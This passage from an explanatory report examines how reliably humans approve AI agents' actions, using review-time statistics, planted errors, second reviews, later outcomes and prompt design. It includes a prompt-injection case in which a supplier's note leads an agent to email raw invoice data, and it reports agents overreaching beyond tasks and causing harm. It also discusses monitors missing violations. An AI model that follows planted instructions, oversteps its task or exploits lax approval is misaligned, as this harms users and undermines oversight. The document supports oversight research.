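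The most encouraging result with real response times comes from choices about food. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used data from an older experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods and then received one food, picked at random, from the pair they chose. Its model predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on from a few examples. With 16 examples, adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. The participants had a good reason to choose honestly, since they got the food.

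### When fast means sure and when it means careless

I expect the drift-diffusion reading to suit thumbs-up ratings of tone or style much better than merges and permission prompts. A person choosing a snack knows what they like, so a fast choice can be right without any inspection. An approver can feel just as sure and still be wrong, because the fault is in a file they never opened.

Even within the drift-diffusion model, a reviewer can be fast for several reasons. The formulas above assume that a person starts with no leaning, but a reviewer may start close to "approve". If they start at s instead of zero, the chance of approving is (1 − e^(−2μ(a + s)))/(1 − e^(−4aμ)). The table compares three ways a reviewer can become fast. Unless otherwise noted, good items have a drift of +1, bad items have a drift of −1, and a is 1.

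| Reviewer | Average time on a good item | Good items approved | Bad items approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to be fast | 0.76 | 88% | 12% |
| Sees clearer items (drift of +3 or −3) | 0.33 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Requires less evidence (a = 0.6) | 0.32 | 77% | 23% |
| Leans towards approval (s = 0.6) | 0.35 | 98% | 44% |

The last three reviewers are about equally fast. An approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by about 400 if the items are clear, but only by about 2 if the reviewer leans towards approval. The simple formula for μ would also overestimate the leaning reviewer's preference for good items, giving 2.7 when the true value is 1.

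Permission prompts encourage users to lean towards approval, because approving lets the work continue and rejecting interrupts it. Comparing two chatbot answers side by side doesn't create a similar bias, as long as the annotator has no reason to favour the left or the right. Response times are therefore a more reliable sign of preference in side-by-side comparisons than in approvals.

Logs offer some clues about whether a fast reviewer is being careful. A reviewer who is fast because the items are clear should slow down for long or unfamiliar ones, while someone who clicks reflexively will take about the same time over everything. It also helps to check whether the reviewer ever rejects anything and whether those rejections make sense. These clues are only suggestive, because a reviewer might slow down for a long command and still not understand it.

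### Measuring the catch rate at each pace

A company can plant errors to test whether the fast reviewers in a particular group are being careful. It calculates the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at each working speed. If fast reviewers catch most of the errors, their speed reflects skill or clear items. If they catch almost none, their approvals are weak evidence of quality, however sure they felt.

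The pace should come from ordinary items just before the planted error, for example the median review time over the previous ten, leaving out any that the reviewer rejected. These results are invented and assume 100 planted errors at each pace. The last two columns assume that reviewers never reject good items, and the last column also assumes that 5% of items are bad.

| Recent pace per item | Errors caught | An approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by | Approved items that are bad |
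|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 5% | 1.05 | 4.8% |
| 2 to 15 seconds | 30% | 1.4 | 3.6% |
| Over 15 seconds | 80% | 5 | 1.0% |

It would be simpler to use the time spent on the planted error itself, but this gives the wrong answer. A person who notices something odd stops, rereads it and perhaps opens a file, so noticing the error causes the long review time. Assume that everyone who catches an error spends more than 15 seconds on it, and that everyone who misses one keeps to their usual pace. The same 300 results then look like this:

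| Time spent on the planted error | Errors shown | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 95 | 0% |
| 2 to 15 seconds | 70 | 0% |
| Over 15 seconds | 135 | 85% |

All 115 catches have moved into the slowest group, including those by people who normally take a second per item. The extra time was a result of catching the error, so a manager would be wrong to conclude from this table that a compulsory 15-second wait would raise the catch rate to 85%.

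Grouping by recent pace avoids that mistake, but it doesn't prove that slowing people down would help. The slower reviewers may be more experienced, or may slow down only when they care about the task. With 100 errors in each group, the 95% intervals are about 2% to 11%, 22% to 40% and 71% to 87%, which are narrow enough to tell the three groups apart but too wide to divide them much further. The time thresholds should also depend on the type of item, since 15 seconds is a long time to spend reviewing a command but a short time for a pull request.

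This method can estimate catch rates for approvals from before the planting began. If 70% of those approvals came at the fastest pace, 20% at the middle pace and 10% at the slowest, the estimated catch rate is 17.5%. The estimate assumes that someone working at a given pace was as careful then as now, but it's still better than applying one average catch rate to every approval.

### What reviewers say and what they do

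Asking reviewers how carefully they work is easier than analysing their logged behaviour, but the answers are hard to interpret. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, yet 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. At least a fifth of respondents therefore claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. The 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers is another reason to doubt the 47.7% figure, though it comes from different people in a different setting.

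The reading speed of a second a line comes from *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment that also compared what reviewers said with where they looked. The 32 participants, all software practitioners, reviewed four Python files. Labels marked some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the original code. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label, so any difference in how they read them came from the label and not the code.

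Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, and they did look at it for longer, by up to 15 seconds or 60% on the most complex passage. But the researchers measured thoroughness by how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, and that distance didn't change. Shorter jumps would have suggested closer, line-by-line reading.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that the participants spent more time without being more thorough. That may be too harsh, since a person can think harder about a line without moving their eyes differently, and earlier work they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The experiment shows that review time can rise by 60% without any visible change in how people read. It can't show whether the extra time was useful, because the researchers put faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found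 them.

People can also understate how much attention they pay. One test manager said they trusted AI code more than human code and didn't pay much attention to the labelled passages unless they had time to spare. Eye tracking showed that the manager actually spent more time on those passages.

### Gaming and privacy

Review time works best as a measure of care when nobody has a reason to manipulate it. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which gave them a reason to hurry. A company that rewards long review times gives reviewers a reason to prolong them. Reviewers can leave a window open, scroll to the bottom and open a few files without reading anything, and a small script could do this for them.

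Gaming of this kind would make the estimates for each pace wrong. If reviewers who catch 5% of errors learn to wait 16 seconds before clicking, and come to make up half of the slowest group, that group's catch rate falls from 80% to about 43%. The company would see this drop only if it kept planting errors, since catching them is much harder to fake than spending time. It should therefore measure the catch rates again whenever it changes what reviewers know about being timed or what depends on their times.

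Logging review behaviour can intrude on reviewers' privacy more than it first appears. Detailed timings can reveal when a person is tired, ill or distracted, and may count against people who read in a second language. Someone using a screen reader may hardly scroll, and so wrongly appear careless. Reviewers who think their manager is watching every pause also have more reason to game the measure, so protecting their privacy should improve the data.

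Most of these methods don't need a permanent record of each person's behaviour. The reviewer's computer can calculate their recent pace and send only one of three labels with each approval. The company can then estimate a catch rate for each label across the whole team, delete the raw timings after a few days, and keep the results out of performance reviews. European data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and a log of every scroll is hard to justify for estimating three catch rates.

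Anonymity can also hide how individual reviewers behave. ProPublica's story relied on an internal spreadsheet that listed Cigna's doctors by name, with the number of cases each had handled. The reporters published three of those names and totals, which must have been unpleasant for the doctors. But a company-wide total would not have shown that one doctor had signed 121,000 denials in two months.

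## Checking approvals against second reviews and later outcomes

Planted errors and review times are evidence about reviewers. A company can also check the approved items themselves, by having someone else review a sample or by tracking what happened to the items after approval. Both methods work on past approvals, including those made before the company planted any errors.

### Blind second review

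Suppose a company has logged 9,700 approvals and wants to estimate how many of the approved items are bad. It can draw 500 approvals at random and have second reviewers examine them. A program should draw the sample from the full list, including items since reverted or deleted, because people who pick examples by hand tend to pick memorable ones. To get separate estimates for fast and slow approvals, the company can sample each group separately, then weight the results by each group's share of all approvals to get an overall estimate.

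Second reviewers should see more than the original reviewer did. For example, someone checking a command that runs a script needs the script and enough time to read it. But second reviewers shouldn't see the original decision or who made it.

The best evidence on hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't (adjusted estimates for women at their first screening). When the first reader cleared the woman, second readers recalled about 2.3% whether or not they could see the decision.

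In breast cancer screening, readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader may expect a clearance whether or not they can see the first reader's decision. That would be a problem for anyone checking approvals, since an approval is more like a clearance than a recall. There is also some evidence that seniority matters. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found in Scottish data that second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than they were, though the researchers couldn't tell who had looked at the earlier opinion. Similarly, a junior developer who sees that the lead engineer approved a change may not look very hard for faults. Hiding the first decision takes almost no effort, so it's worth doing even though the evidence is mixed.

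The company should also add some rejected items and planted errors to the sample, because hiding the decisions is pointless if second reviewers know that every item was approved.

Second reviewers also reject good work. The AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review patches without telling them who or what had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Much of the disagreement was probably about taste, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these 47 patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. They also had to work without the projects' usual automated tests.

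The share of approved items that second reviewers reject is therefore not the bad-item rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct it, using the second reviewers' own error rates. Suppose they reject 30 of the 500 items, or 6%. In tests, they caught 80 of 100 planted errors and wrongly rejected 2 of 100 good items. The estimated bad-item rate among approvals is then

(0.06 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 5.1%.

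Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that grade answers, and give a confidence interval that allows for errors in all three measured rates. Without their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√(r(1 − r)/n + b²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − b)²f(1 − f)/m₀) / (c − f),

where r is the share of the n sampled items that second reviewers reject, b is the corrected estimate, c and f are the second reviewers' catch and false-rejection rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good test items. Here it comes to 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%. More than half of the variance comes from measuring f on only 100 good items.

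A better approach is to have a third person settle each of the 30 rejections, as English screening centres do when their readers disagree. If the third person confirms 20 and is right about all 30, false rejections no longer affect the estimate. The estimate is then 20/500 divided by the 80% catch rate, or 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 7%, which is roughly half as wide as it was before the 30 extra reviews.

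A second reviewer's rejections need checking against later outcomes more than a first reviewer's do, because the first reviewer has already caught the obvious faults. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a Dutch programme, adding a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. About 21% of the recalls under single reading found a cancer, compared with 13% of the recalls added by the second reader.

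A language model could review far more items than a person, but the company would have to measure its catch rate too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and the automated gate meant to stop faulty versions. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The grading model often detected such defects, but nobody had connected its quality scores to the gate. Adjusting for the catch rate can't correct a result like this, because if a reviewer rejects nothing, the estimated bad-item rate is zero for any catch rate above zero and undefined if the catch rate is zero.

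### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two people independently review the same items, the overlap between their findings can show how much both of them missed. Suppose A finds 20 bad items, B finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. B's 15 serve as a sample of all the bad items, and A caught 6 of them, so A's catch rate is about 6/15, or 40%. If A's 20 are 40% of the total, there are about 50 bad items:

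total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

Together they found 29 different items, so about 21 remain unseen. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. The 95% interval for A's catch rate is about 20% to 64%. The Chapman estimate, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a total of (21 × 16)/7 − 1 = 47. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates. Someone also has to confirm each finding before the total is estimated, because two people's false alarms seldom coincide and so inflate the total.

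Even with plenty of data, the method fails if both reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose there are 100 bad items, and 50 of them are inside scripts that neither reviewer can see. A catches 40% of the visible ones and B catches 30%, so A finds 20, B finds 15 and both find 6, as before. The estimated total is still 50, half the true number, and A's estimated catch rate is still 40%, twice the true rate of 20%.

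Even partial blind spots can make reviewers look more thorough than they are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 75% of easy faults and 8% of hard ones, as in two of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. If there are equal numbers of both kinds, the overlap between their findings would suggest that each catches about 69% of all faults, when the true rate is about 42%. The estimate is too high because the two reviewers mostly find the same easy faults.

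Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced less than one. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. A company that uses two models as reviewers A and B will probably get an estimate of total errors that is much too low.

Reviewers with different specialities make the estimated total too high, because their findings overlap too little. For example, one may find security holes while the other finds calculation mistakes. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a case with no overlap, where the formula divides by zero. For two people of similar background, shared blind spots are probably the bigger problem, so it's safest to treat the total as a minimum and the catch rate as a maximum.

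### Dawid–Skene and its weakness for reflexive approval

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It needs several people's verdicts on the same items, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm the findings first. It works as follows:

1. Give each item a starting chance of being bad, such as the share of its reviewers who rejected it.
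2. Treat those chances as correct and calculate each reviewer's error rates. The catch rate is the sum of the chances for the items that the reviewer rejected, divided by the sum for all the items they reviewed. For the false-rejection rate, do the same with one minus each chance. The average chance is the overall bad-item rate.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the chance that each item is bad.
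4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For example, suppose step 2 gives a bad-item rate of 5%. Reviewer A catches 80% of bad items and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, while B and C each catch 10% and wrongly reject 1%. If A rejects an item and the other two approve it, a majority vote would call it good. In step 3, the weight for "bad" is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0324 and the weight for "good" is 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0186. The chance that the item is bad is therefore 0.0324/(0.0324 + 0.0186), or about 64%. A's rejection outweighs the two approvals because B and C approve most bad items too.

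At least three reviewers are needed. Two reviewers give three independent numbers (how often both reject, only A does, and only B does) to estimate five unknowns, while three reviewers give seven numbers for seven unknowns.

The method assumes that each person's behaviour is constant and that people's errors are independent of each other once we know whether the item is good or bad (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). If these assumptions hold, it can cope with many poor reviewers. It can also pick out a few experts from a crowd of people answering at random, a situation in which a majority vote does badly (*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, 2013).

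People who approve by reflex don't answer at random, though. Suppose four reviewers approve everything and a fifth checks carefully. If the method starts from the majority verdict, it rates every item as good, so it counts no mistakes for the four and treats every rejection by the fifth as an error. Step 3 then rates every item as good again, and the calculation stops.

The results can be just as wrong when the reflexive reviewers do reject some items. Take 10,000 items, of which 500 are bad. Automated tests fail on 100 of the bad items and, by mistake, on 100 good ones. Three reviewers reject an item exactly when they see the "tests failed" warning, and a fourth reads everything. With these data, the best-fitting Dawid–Skene solution is:

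| | True value | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-item rate | 5% | 2% |
| Catch rate, careful reviewer | 80% | 41% |
| Catch rate, each reflexive reviewer | 20% | 100% |
| False-rejection rate, careful reviewer | 1% | 4.2% |
| False-rejection rate, each reflexive reviewer | 1.1% | 0% |

The method assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so the only good explanation for three people always agreeing is that they are always right. It therefore equates "bad" with "has a warning" and ranks the only person who reads the code as the worst reviewer. More data won't help, because the model fits these data perfectly.

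*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, allows that judges may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias, and it updates both explanations as new judgements arrive. A simpler remedy is to measure error rates only on planted errors and items whose answers someone has settled, and then use step 3 alone. Adding a few known answers to the data may not be enough, since thousands of unlabelled items can outweigh them.

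### What later outcomes reveal

Reviewers can share a blind spot, but a program that crashes does so whatever they thought of it. Later outcomes are therefore a useful check on approvals, though a slow and incomplete one:

| Outcome | Usual delay | What it misses | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | Hours to weeks | Faults nobody noticed, or that someone patched instead | Changes of plan; a project's habits |
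| Later fix | Days to months | Faults that surface late or need a fix in another file | How many people use the code; whether anyone has time to fix it |
| Incident | Days to years | Faults that nothing has triggered yet; harm that nobody traced back | Traffic, attackers and other safeguards |
| Edit still in place | Weeks to months | Bad code in files that nobody opens | New features that require rewriting good code |

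Measuring how often approved code later needs fixing takes careful checking. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests from coding agents for 30 days. For 22.9% of them, someone merged a fix that touched one of the same files. Only 4.5% had a fix that corrected something the original change had introduced, according to a language model that had been tested against human judgements. Half of the fixes came within a week. The 4.5% is a minimum, because the search missed fixes made after 30 days and fixes in other files.

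In the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for human merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is reasonable evidence that more faults got through in agents' work, but agents also made about 70% of the fixes to their own merges. An agent that fixes its own faults will have more recorded fixes than one that leaves them for others to find.

Difficult changes also attract both more review and more fixes, so the two can rise together even if reviewing introduces no faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, pull requests with ten times as much recorded review activity had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix.

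Whether edits persist is the hardest outcome to interpret. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 projects for about a year and found that people changed or removed lines written by agents at about the same overall rate as lines written by humans. But agents' code had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, which a company would have missed if it measured only whether edits persisted.

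The result can also depend on the statistical method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same code in many ways. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people modified the agent Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines at once. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed that Devin's code was modified sooner.

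Some faults never show up in later outcomes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 merged changes meant to make software faster and found that 9 gave no significant gain or made it slower. People have little reason to revert a change that does nothing, so the company would have to run such a test itself to find these faults.

A company can estimate how many faults its outcome data miss by treating those data as reviewer B. Suppose the 500 approvals in the blind sample are six months old, and people had already reverted or fixed 5 of the 20 confirmed bad items. The outcome data would then include about 25% of bad approvals, with an interval of 11% to 47%. If people had reverted or fixed 120 of the 9,700 approved items because of a fault, the company would estimate that about 480 were bad. An estimate like this would make the flat revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied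 more informative.

### Rejected items have no outcomes

Nobody can observe what a rejected change would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial.

Outcomes alone can therefore show how many approved items were bad, but not what share of all bad items the reviewers caught. In the running example, 5% of the 9,700 approved items were bad, so 485 bad items got through. The catch rate also depends on how many of the 300 rejected items were bad, so the company has to audit some of those too.

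A rejected pull request isn't necessarily bad. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents. Only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, while 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicated work or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. If the company's 300 rejections were similar, between 107 and 206 would be bad, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were, and the reviewers' catch rate would be between 18% and 30%. Counting every rejection as a catch would give 38%.

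Second reviewers can judge a sample of rejected items the same way they judge approved ones. The company can also run rejected code in a test environment to see what happens, whereas a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Differences between reviewers can also help show how many rejections were justified. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach. Suppose a company assigns items at random to a lenient reviewer, who approves 99%, and a strict one, who approves 90%. Outcomes later show that 4% of the lenient reviewer's approvals were bad and 1% of the strict one's. Per 1,000 items, the lenient reviewer let through about 40 bad items and the strict one 9. The lenient reviewer also approved 90 more items, so about 31 of those 90 were bad. About a third of the strict reviewer's extra rejections were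 therefore justified, even though the company never sees how the rejected items would have turned out. The calculation assumes that the strict reviewer would also have rejected everything the lenient one did, and it doesn't work if reviewers choose their own items.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has used outcomes to compare human approval with its automated check. It had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically checked ones. The rate was higher for manually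 approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is weaker evidence for the automated check than it seems, because it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 automatic ones, serious harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automatic ones, reversing the result. The result reverses whenever the systems flag automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged each kind, and the flagged sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

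Users also chose their own mode, since the automated check didn't become the default until August. People who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. On the other hand, the automated check lets Claude work longer without stopping, which gives a session more chances to go wrong. Users in manual sessions also may not have approved every action, since 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands by June.

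The grader's mistakes matter less if they were equally common in both groups. Missing half of the harmful sessions in each group would leave the ratio unchanged, and false alarms would make the reported ratio smaller than the true one. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of harmless sessions as harmful, most of the 2.4% would be false alarms, but most of the 6.3% would be real. The comparison would be misleading only if the grader treated the two modes differently, perhaps by judging an action more leniently when it could see that an automated check had passed it.

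A fairer test would assign sessions to manual or automatic mode at random and grade them whether or not they were flagged. But serious harm is rare. If it occurred in 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3 of every 100,000 automatic ones, a company would need to grade roughly 800,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company could reduce the grading by checking most of the flagged sessions and a small random sample of the rest, then weighting each session by the inverse of its chance of being sampled.

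## Designing approval requests that people read

A developer can use statistical correction to estimate that 485 of 9,700 approved items are bad, but not to identify them, so training on the record still rewards all 485. It therefore makes sense to improve the requests before correcting the answers. If 5% of items are bad and reviewers wrongly reject 1% of good ones, raising the share of bad items they catch from 13.6% to 50% cuts the bad share of approved items from 4.4% to 2.6%.

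### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts to them but only 3% of its permission prompts, Anthropic reports. Many of the same people presumably answer both, so general carelessness is a poor explanation. The gap has several other possible causes, and a company could test each of them:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
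|---|---|---|
| Plans come up less often | Randomly vary how many prompts users get | Users catch more planted errors when prompts are rarer |
| Plans are easier to judge | Show the same commands with and without a plain account of their effects | Users catch more planted errors with the account |
| Plans are more often bad | Have independent reviewers judge random plans and commands | They also reject far more plans |
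| Plans are open to taste | Show each plan to several people | People disagree about the same plan |
| Refusing a plan costs less, since no work has started | Let the agent carry on with other work after a refusal | Users refuse more bad commands |

Some evidence suggests that the frequency of prompts isn't the main reason people approve them without reading. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. They may, though, have already picked up the habit of clicking through prompts in their ordinary work.

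### Showing what an action will do

Permission prompts are often very hard to judge. In one example from Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 290 file-damage reports, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt shows a dense shell script and includes an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can edit. A user who takes that option to get past one confusing prompt has also approved future `sed -i` edits to any of those files.

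A prompt can also be easy to read and still omit a fact the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to save the raw rows of each invoice in a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks permission to email to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

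The study compared four ways of presenting approval requests, with 20 volunteers using each. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action, and another gave its exact details. A third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, a consequence display, contained the same facts as the log but also stated their combined effect above the buttons, for example that the attachment contains material from the raw rows. It linked this statement to the relevant events and left the user to judge whether the action broke the instructions.

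| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | An approval multiplies the odds that a request is legitimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.7 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.1 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around consequences is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

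People also refused more legitimate requests as the displays became more detailed, so part of the gain came from greater suspicion. But they did get better at telling good requests from bad. Their d′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence display.

The consequence display didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the display and 7 of 30 with the log. Catch rates would probably be lower at work, where far fewer than half of all requests are bad. People also took 17 seconds longer per request with the display than with the short description, which adds up to 14 minutes over 50 requests.

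A display like this also needs software that correctly traces where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. Its detection rate for violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64% when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete. Users don't see the consequences that the monitor misses, and they may find the remaining summary reassuring. The researchers suggest testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries, which seems like the most important next experiment.

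Better displays can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a web-browsing agent's record of its work to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, and when people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

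People who accepted wrong answers in these studies often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier round of testing that compared three designs, people found errors least often when shown a flowchart of that process. An approval request should probably focus on what the action will change and give less space to the agent's process.

The effort needed to check a request also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. By that standard, a long explanation of a two-line command would not help, because checking it would take more effort than judging the command without it.

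### Asking less often

A study of 113 people without software backgrounds suggests that users don't automatically pay more attention to each approval request when they receive fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

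One group approved every action. For another group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model filters | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
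| Average prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who set their own rules than among people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Most of the overreach in the group with their own rules went ahead because users said yes when asked, rather than because their rules were permissive. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

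The group with rules approved 67% of the prompts they saw for overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. That comparison is slightly unfair, because "never" rules had already removed some actions that people would have refused. But the 39.6% in the table counts those actions as blocked, so their removal can't explain the overall gap. The study doesn't establish why people with rules were more lenient. Perhaps they felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the danger.

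People in the model-filtered group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and 70% of their prompts were for overreach instead of 39%, yet they blocked slightly less of it. Fewer prompts might still help over a working day, because participants finished the study in about 11 minutes on average, which left little time for habituation to develop. Some people may also have wanted the $12 travel insurance, so an overreaching action isn't always bad for the user.

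Narrower standing permissions are another way to cut prompts without the risks of broad allow-rules. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, which lets a user choose "always allow" for something as narrow as searches inside one project folder and asks again if the agent searches elsewhere. In a study, 16 participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the permission covered a whole tool. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's calls through without a prompt because an earlier permission covered them.

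This doesn't show that people read the prompts. Before the study, only 3 of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" to get rid of them. They may have been dismissing ConLeash's prompts too, though with much safer results. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions, ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had allowed, while tool-wide permissions flagged none. Somebody still has to refuse the flagged calls, and Yan's results suggest that many people won't. ConLeash also adds 4.7 seconds of model time per call, although storing results in advance would remove most of the delay.

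An approval request can also come after the action. Zhong and colleagues' filesystem holds back the agent's changes for one final review. A user who couldn't have judged a setup script from its name can then see that it added an unknown key to the file controlling who may log in. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer user interactions than ordinary prompts and matched their 99% success rate. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage itself, which left less for the user to find.

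Later review doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the 290 reports, so an agent still needs permission before reading sensitive files. People may also approve a long final list without reading it. Counting interactions and completed tasks doesn't measure how many bad changes they would spot in it.

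Rare prompts leave users with little recent practice at judging commands. Claude Code normally uses an automated check instead of prompts, but it returns to manual approval when the agent can't make progress after the check blocks it three times in a row, or twenty times in a session. Users then have to start judging commands just when the agent has been attempting things it shouldn't.

### Requests that need an answer

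An approval request can ask for something that people can't supply without reading the request. Psychologists call designs that interrupt quick acceptance "cognitive forcing". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

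When the advice about the ingredient was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without. Forcing improved both results, but people who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right.

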